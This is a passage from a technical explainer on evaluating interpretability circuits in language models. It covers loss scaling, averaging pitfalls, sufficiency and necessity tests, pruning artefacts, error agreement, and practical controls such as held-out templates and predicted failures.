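If a circuit gives the right token a higher logit on every sequence, but by only 0.6, its two-token loss is 0.44. Multiplying the logits by 4 raises the difference to 2.4 and lowers the loss to 0.09, without changing which token has the higher logit. Adding a shift to the logits changes the loss only if the shift differs between tokens, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the softmax output.

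After this correction, the loss measures how consistently a circuit separates the two answers, but not whether it does so as strongly as the full model. Gao and colleagues say it's unclear whether the correction is principled in general. It can also remove parts of a circuit. In the nested-bracket task, deleting the last MLP layer increased the loss, but Gao and colleagues could leave the layer out by rescaling one residual stream channel. They caution that rescaling can hide computation that the model really performs.

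Many language models also amplify what a pruned circuit writes, because they divide the final residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Pruning makes the stream smaller, so what is left is divided by a smaller number. If the full model writes 10 in the direction of the right answer and the stream's size is 5, the result is 2. A circuit that writes only 1 gets the same result if the size has fallen to 0.5.

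The replication tested this by fixing the divisor at its value in the full model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. In one model, the larger circuits generalised better to sentences with two names of the same gender, but in a smaller model they generalised worse. Freezing the divisor therefore removes one way for a small circuit to reach the target loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting circuit works like the full model.

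A low loss also doesn't show that the model depends on the circuit. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) therefore counts the connections required to reach targets on held-out examples for both sufficiency (how well the circuit does the task alone) and necessity (how much performance drops when the circuit is removed). The study replaces the weight matrices of GPT-2 small with products of sparse matrices and compares the result with a model trained by OpenAI's method. The two models predict ordinary text about equally well, with losses of 3.44 and 3.45.

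On the docstring task and the task with John and Mary, removing the circuits from the model trained with OpenAI's method barely reduced performance, or even improved it. The new method's circuits passed the test on all four tasks. Gao and colleagues found that removing their circuits severely harmed performance, but their sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand, while the comparison model kept about a third of its weights, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

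### Averaging over pairs

Recovery is a ratio, so there are two ways to average it over n pairs. A researcher can calculate recovery for each pair and take the mean, or add up all the changes and divide by the sum of all the gaps:

- mean of ratios = (1/n) · Σ_i (change_i / gap_i)
- ratio of sums = Σ_i change_i / Σ_i gap_i

These can differ widely when one pair has a small gap:

| Pair | Gap between clean and corrupted | Change from the patch | Recovery |
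|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 300% |

The mean of the ratios is 117%, while the ratio of the sums is 30%. Pair 3 contributes little information because the model barely distinguishes its two snippets, but it dominates the mean of the ratios. Filtering out pairs with small gaps helps, as does using the ratio of the sums.

Zhang and Nanda found a similar problem with a metric that Stolfo and colleagues had used for arithmetic in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With r as the right answer to the clean prompt and w as the right answer to the corrupted one, it is:

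½ · [(P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)) / P_corrupted(r) + (P_corrupted(w) − P_patched(w)) / P_patched(w)]

The first term divides by the probability of the clean answer in the corrupted run. When the corruption replaced the numbers with other numbers, this probability was usually tiny, and the metric peaked extremely sharply at some layers. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 9 to the bracket, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 1. The small denominator therefore magnified real differences between layers.

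Averages can also hide effects of opposite sign. If a patch raises the logit difference by 2 in half of the pairs and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the mean is zero. The same happens with direct logit attribution in the `class_init` task. A head that always promotes the first argument raises the logit difference when that argument is right and lowers it when it's wrong, so its average over a balanced set is zero. Plotting the effect for each pair or averaging separately for each answer reveals such a head.

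That plot is still needed alongside a confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty of the average rather than the spread of the pairs. The interval for `break` extends about 9 percentage points on either side of 25.4%. If that figure is the mean of 100 independent recoveries, the standard deviation between pairs would be nearly 50 points. Many pairs would then show recovery below zero, and many others above 70%.

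The bootstrap is a common way to obtain an interval. The researcher draws thousands of random samples of 100 pairs from the original 100, allowing repeats, and calculates the average of each sample. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. This assumes that the pairs are independent, but 100 pairs built from five variable names are not, because a peculiarity of one name affects about 20 of them. Drawing names instead of pairs, and including all the pairs that belong to each name drawn, gives an interval that better accounts for this dependence.

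The threshold of two standard deviations in Zhang and Nanda's docstring experiment compares heads with one another, so it doesn't show how much a head's average would change with a new set of prompts.

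## How can one tell that a circuit is not an artefact of its template?

A template fixes most of the code around an answer, so a circuit that works on every snippet made from it may depend on something that all the snippets happen to share. Researchers who report a circuit often make three claims at once, and each claim needs its own test. For a circuit that closes strings with the right quote, they would be:

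| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit can close the template's strings by itself | Ablate everything else and check the answers |
| Necessity | The model can't close the template's strings without it | Ablate only the circuit and check the answers |
| Generality | The model closes strings this way in other code too | Predict what the full model will do on different code, then run it |

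A model with two separate routes to the answer has two sufficient circuits, and neither is necessary. A component that every later layer relies on may be necessary for the task without being specific to it. The original experiment on the eight docstring heads tested only whether they were sufficient, and only on the template used to find them.

### Counting brackets by averaging

The best evidence for generality among OpenAI's twenty tasks comes from `bracket_counting`, in which a model ends a flat list with one closing bracket and a nested list with two. Gao and colleagues describe the circuit in three steps:

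1. **Detecting.** The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream.
2. **Averaging.** A head in layer 2 combines these channels into one signal, v. Its query is close to zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to all n tokens so far and writes the average, (1/n) · Σ v_j, to a channel that represents depth.
3. **Thresholding.** A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query and raises the score of the double bracket only if the depth is high enough.

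The third step relies on an attention sink, a learned constant s that competes with the tokens for attention. The share of attention that goes to the tokens is:

Σ_j exp(q·k_j) / (exp(s) + Σ_j exp(q·k_j))

Suppose there are 20 tokens and s is 10. If the depth signal q·k doubles from 4 in a flat list to 8 in a nested list, the tokens' combined share of the attention rises from 5% to 73%.

An average is a poor way to count brackets, and it should fail in predictable ways. The following numbers are invented, with a threshold of 0.15:

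| Snippet | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket | One bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket | Two brackets |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two brackets | One bracket |

Gao and colleagues found both failures. The unpruned model made errors on long nested lists, and these errors varied with the strength of the depth channel. When a comment before a flat list contained unmatched opening brackets, the model predicted two closing brackets instead of one.

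This is stronger evidence than a high score on the template. The circuit description specified both what kind of input would cause an error and what the wrong answer would be. A description that only fitted the template would have been unlikely to get both right.

Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability, so the weakness isn't unique to sparse models. It is less clear that the dense models count by averaging, since they could fail on long lists for some other reason. The team doesn't report that the misleading comment also causes errors in dense models.

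The published diagram also simplifies the model, showing 7 nodes and 4 connections but leaving out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7. Layer 3 largely repeats the count from layer 2. When the team replaced layer 3's contribution to the depth channel with a rescaled copy of layer 2's, the loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. Repetition therefore accounts for most, but not all, of layer 3's effect on that channel.

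Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuits found by pruning were necessary by ablating them and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks collapsed, and removing larger circuits did slightly more damage. This rules out a complete backup route elsewhere in the model. It doesn't show that the circuits are specific to their tasks, because removing a component that the model uses for everything would also ruin performance. Measuring the loss on unrelated code after the same ablation would help to distinguish task-specific circuits from general-purpose components.

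### Circuits that pruning can invent

Pruning searches a huge number of possible circuits for one that gives the right answers, so it may find one that the full model doesn't use. In February 2026, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reported several signs of this, including the nonsense task that pruning solved with about 30 nodes.

A researcher tested OpenAI's main result by training four two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of short English stories. One model was dense, and the other three were sparse, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero. Two of the tasks tested pronouns and one tested punctuation, and none involved Python. The result mostly held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks, but only two did on the punctuation task.

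The researcher then compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning. For "when rita went to the woods, she", one head in the full model attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit kept some of that head's value channels but none of its queries or keys, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still produced the right pronoun without the step that the full model uses to find the name, because the remaining value channels responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

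`bracket_counting` also relies on equal attention, but its averaging step is unlikely to be the same kind of artefact, because the predicted failures occurred in the unpruned model.

Other nodes changed roles. In the replication, one responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one, and another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In both cases, an explanation based on the pruned activations would have been wrong about the full model. Circuits pruned from different random starting points also disagreed on sentences with two names of the same gender.

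These results are a warning about the method, but they don't refute any particular Python circuit. The replication also differed from OpenAI's procedure in an important way: it set removed activations to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas OpenAI used averages. The researcher later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but would have needed about 100 nodes for simple pronoun matching.

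A commenter who appears to belong to the OpenAI team was surprised by this because, in their own experiments, averages had generally given smaller circuits than zeros. The commenter also called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp".

A second commenter, who had seen similar problems in another kind of circuit analysis, suggested a cause. Suppose a retained node adds 1 to the right answer's lead, and two omitted nodes add 6 and −6:

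| Omitted nodes left running | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Both | +1 |
| Neither | +1 |
| Only the node that adds 6 | +7 |
| Only the node that adds −6 | −5 |

Ablating both omitted nodes together leaves the answer unchanged, so they look irrelevant, even though each has a much larger effect than the retained node. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which omitted nodes to ablate to maximize the loss. The adversary would have to make one choice for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit random noise in individual prompts and make even a faithful circuit fail.

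Another objection concerned earlier studies in which researchers got good performance on vision tasks by masking parts of networks with random weights. The commenter pointed out that searching through enough random pieces of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, but that the screw's shape is still informative about its purpose. This point is fair but incomplete, because whether a circuit is informative depends on how easily the same search finds an equally small one for a task the model never learned.

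### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

Sufficiency tests usually compare a circuit's answers with the right answers. A circuit can therefore score well by being right where the model is wrong, which makes it a good solution to the task but a poor description of the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured agreement with the model separately for its successes and its errors:

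- A_ok = share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives
- A_err = share of the model's wrong answers for which the circuit gives the same wrong answer

The test used 10,000 docstring prompts with 14 candidate names each. The model was wrong on 3,536 of the prompts. The table shows results for the original circuit, two circuits found by ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, and one found by EAP-IG, a gradient-based method.

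| Circuit | Replacement for omitted activations | A_ok | A_err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 heads | Average | 77% | 36% |
| Original, 8 heads | Corrupted snippet | 47% | 39% |
| ACDC, 52 connections | Average | 75% | 37% |
| ACDC, 52 connections | Corrupted snippet | 59% | 42% |
| ACDC, 129 connections | Average | 68% | 53% |
| ACDC, 129 connections | Corrupted snippet | 72% | 56% |
| EAP-IG, 500 connections | Average | 66% | 69% |
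| EAP-IG, 500 connections | Corrupted snippet | 66% | 66% |

The two agreement rates imply that the original circuit picks the same name as the model on only about 62% of all prompts. Its faithfulness is 1.017 when computed from averages, which on its own would suggest that it reproduces the model's performance almost perfectly. Averaging the logit difference hides the fact that the circuit and the model often succeed and fail on different prompts.

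The 36% agreement on errors is still far above the 7% expected from random guesses among 14 names, so the circuit captures part of what goes wrong. A smaller gap between the columns does not always mean a better circuit. When the replacement changes from an average to a corrupted snippet, the original circuit's gap shrinks mainly because the circuit reproduces fewer of the model's correct answers.

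The circuit agrees with the model less often on errors than on correct answers, and close calls that any small disturbance would flip explain little of this gap. To check, Zhang and colleagues matched each error with a correct answer for which the model's top two names were about as far apart. With averages, the original docstring circuit then agreed with the model on 73% of the correct answers but only 36% of the errors.

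The gap was much wider in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must name the person who receives an object. With averages, one manual and three automated circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The model made just 884 errors in 100,000 prompts, so these errors barely affected an overall score.

The researchers then searched for attention heads that would make the manual circuit reproduce the errors it had missed. Adding 63 head-position combinations raised agreement on errors from 14% to 75% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with a similar structure reached between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%. Without this control, a rise to 29% might have been mistaken for evidence that the chosen heads mattered.

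Some of the recovered errors depended on a word that the template treats as filler. In "Courtney gave a bone to", the object shouldn't affect who receives it. But when the researchers gave the added heads information about "snack" instead of the original object, the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of 137 recovered errors. A study that used only one object would have missed this.

A researcher who wants to know how a model can succeed may accept a circuit that leaves out the causes of the model's errors, but one who claims to explain the model's behaviour on the template can't. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as a necessary test but not a sufficient one. The test requires prompts the model gets wrong, which filtering by success removes, so it makes sense to set those prompts aside instead of deleting them.

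### How many new prompts are enough?

A circuit can be right on every prompt used to find it and still fail on a few new ones. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) measured this in a model the size of GPT-2 small, trained on web text and modified to make exact checks easier. The two tasks were closing a quotation with the right mark and choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket.

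His pilot set had a simpler problem, in that its 128 prompts turned out to be 16 prompts repeated eight times. He then ran three rounds with new prompts, and after each round he added the prompts he had tested on to the set for selecting the next circuits.

| Prompts used for selection | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
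| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The bracket circuit got everything right only after it had grown to include all 144 attention heads in the model, by which point it no longer explained much. The quote circuit looked perfect twice, but then a version with 17 connections failed once in the last round.

A circuit can score perfectly on a limited sample and still have such failures. If it fails on a share p of all prompts, its chance of passing n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A circuit that passes 256 new prompts could still fail on about 1.2% of the prompts that the template can produce, and one that passes 512 could fail on 0.6%. The calculation applies only to prompts drawn from the same template, not to other code.

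Somani also used a solver, a program that either proves a statement for every case in a defined set or returns a counterexample. In one test, the solver checked short symbolic programs meant to describe circuits from OpenAI's sparse models. A program for quotes matched all the examples used to fit it, but the solver found an input on which the program chose a double quote and a small network trained to imitate the circuit chose a single quote. A program for counting brackets passed on every input in its set.

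For the larger model, he eventually built a circuit he could verify by replacing the attention of two heads with symbolic rules and adjusting only the weights attached to those heads. One of the two was unnecessary, and the final quote circuit has three connections and passed every check on 1,280 prompts. The proof covers only those prompts and the modified model, so it doesn't show that the original model closes quotations in the same way. The solver also found a counterexample outside the set.

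His ablations show why sufficiency and necessity need separate tests. Before he installed the rules, he removed the two attention heads in the selected quote circuit, and the model still closed 1,256 of the 1,280 quotations correctly. Removing the whole circuit left 710 correct, not far above the 640 expected from guessing. The two heads therefore had a backup on 98% of the prompts.

### Outside the template

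Even a circuit that is exact on one template may not be the one the model uses on another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the task with two names. In GPT-2, the circuits varied mainly with which name came first, while in Pythia-160M they varied more with small changes in wording. A researcher who writes only one template is therefore also choosing which of these circuits to find.

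The docstring circuit raises a similar question about head 1.4, which attends to the preceding name in the function definition and to the word after an earlier `param` in the docstring. Researchers later examined the head on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, or about 5 million attention patterns. They assigned a pattern to a known behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the attention.

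Attention to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity, in which the head attends to the markers at the start or end of a text. A large share of patterns fitted none of the categories, including about 87% of those at line breaks followed by three or seven spaces. In many of these, the head seemed to attend from one line break to an earlier one with deeper indentation.

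To find out whether the model uses these behaviours, they wrote a template for each of three of them and forced the head to attend only to the start of the text. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model's top prediction was right.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Head intact | Head blocked at the relevant token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding what followed an earlier copy of the token | 120 | 93% | 25% |
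| Finding a more deeply indented line | 50 | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to the preceding tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the average probability of the right token still fell from 0.87 to 0.40. Blocking the head at other positions had little effect. The docstring template had revealed two real functions of the head, but not the one whose loss did the most damage in these tests. The percentages also come from templates, so they don't measure how often each behaviour matters in ordinary code.

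*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* studies when a single weight matters anywhere in text like the model's training data, rather than on a chosen task. For each sampled MLP weight, the researchers set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules describing these places as short Python functions, such as a test for whether the current token is inside a double-quoted string.

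To score a rule f, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

recovery(f) = 1 − (loss with the weight only where f applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

The reverse test kept the weight only where the rule doesn't apply. The final score is the smaller of the first recovery and one minus the reverse recovery. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If keeping it only inside double quotes leaves an increase of 0.001, the first recovery is 0.90. If keeping it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0095, the reverse recovery is 0.05. The score is the smaller of 0.90 and 0.95, which is 0.90. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

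The pass rates show how much an explanation can owe to the text from which it was written:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In Pythia-70m, about one weight in eight seemed to have a simple explanation, but almost none of those explanations were reliable on new text. In the Python model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed the strictest test. This is encouraging for sparse models, but most of their weights still lack a short explanation that works across the training distribution. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the model's computation.

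### A practical set of controls

The following controls apply these lessons to a circuit found with paired snippets:

| Control | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out names | Reserve some names before generating any pairs | The circuit works only with familiar names |
| Held-out templates | Change the layout but keep the rule for the answer | The full model succeeds but the circuit fails |
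| Shuffled pairs | Copy activations from a different pair | The patch still restores the original answer |
| Random heads | Test random circuits of the same size | Many do as well as the proposed circuit |
| Nonsense task | Run the same search with arbitrary answers | It finds a circuit of similar size and accuracy |
| Predicted failures | Specify an input and the resulting error in advance | The full model doesn't make the error |

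**Held-out names and templates.** Splitting the pairs at random doesn't hold out names, because the same names will appear in both halves. A researcher could make a held-out docstring template by lengthening the descriptions or putting another function before the documented one. A docstring style without the word `param` tests something different, since the circuit relies on that word. If the circuit fails on that style, its scope is limited, but it may still correctly explain how the model handles the original style.

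One test is to shuffle the pairs. Suppose one docstring pair has the answer `shape` and another has `price`. If a head carries the answer itself, copying its activation from the `price` pair's clean run into the `shape` pair's corrupted run should promote `price`, not `shape`. If `shape` returns anyway, the head may be supplying something general, such as the fact that an argument name comes next. In the string-closing task, shuffling among snippets with double quotes should change little, because they all have the same answer.

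The docstring circuit has three heads in layer 0, two in layer 1, one in layer 2 and two in layer 3. There are 351,232 ways to choose that many heads from each layer. A researcher can test 1,000 of these sets at random and calculate (k + 1) / 1,001, where k is the number that do at least as well as the real circuit. But most random sets lack heads 3.0 and 3.6, which copy the answer, so even a mediocre circuit that includes them would look good by comparison. Keeping those two heads in every set tests whether the other six contribute anything, and leaves 12,544 ways to choose those six.

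A **nonsense task** is mainly useful as a control for pruning, which can combine components until they produce almost any answer. For string closing, the target might be `def` after a double quote and `for` after a single one. Ordinary patching has less need of this control because the full model would show hardly any gap between two such answers, so the pairs would fail the usual check before the search began.

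**Predicted failures.** These are the hardest to design, but they test generality most directly. The docstring circuit copies the argument that comes after the last one documented. Listing two arguments in reverse order should therefore mislead it:

```python
def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):
    """garden letter music

    :param size: silver morning
    :param state: window bridge
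    :param
```

In the definition, `size` comes after `state`, so the circuit should predict `size`, even though the docstring has already described it. If the full model predicts `shape` instead, it must be using information that the circuit leaves out, such as which arguments the docstring has already described.
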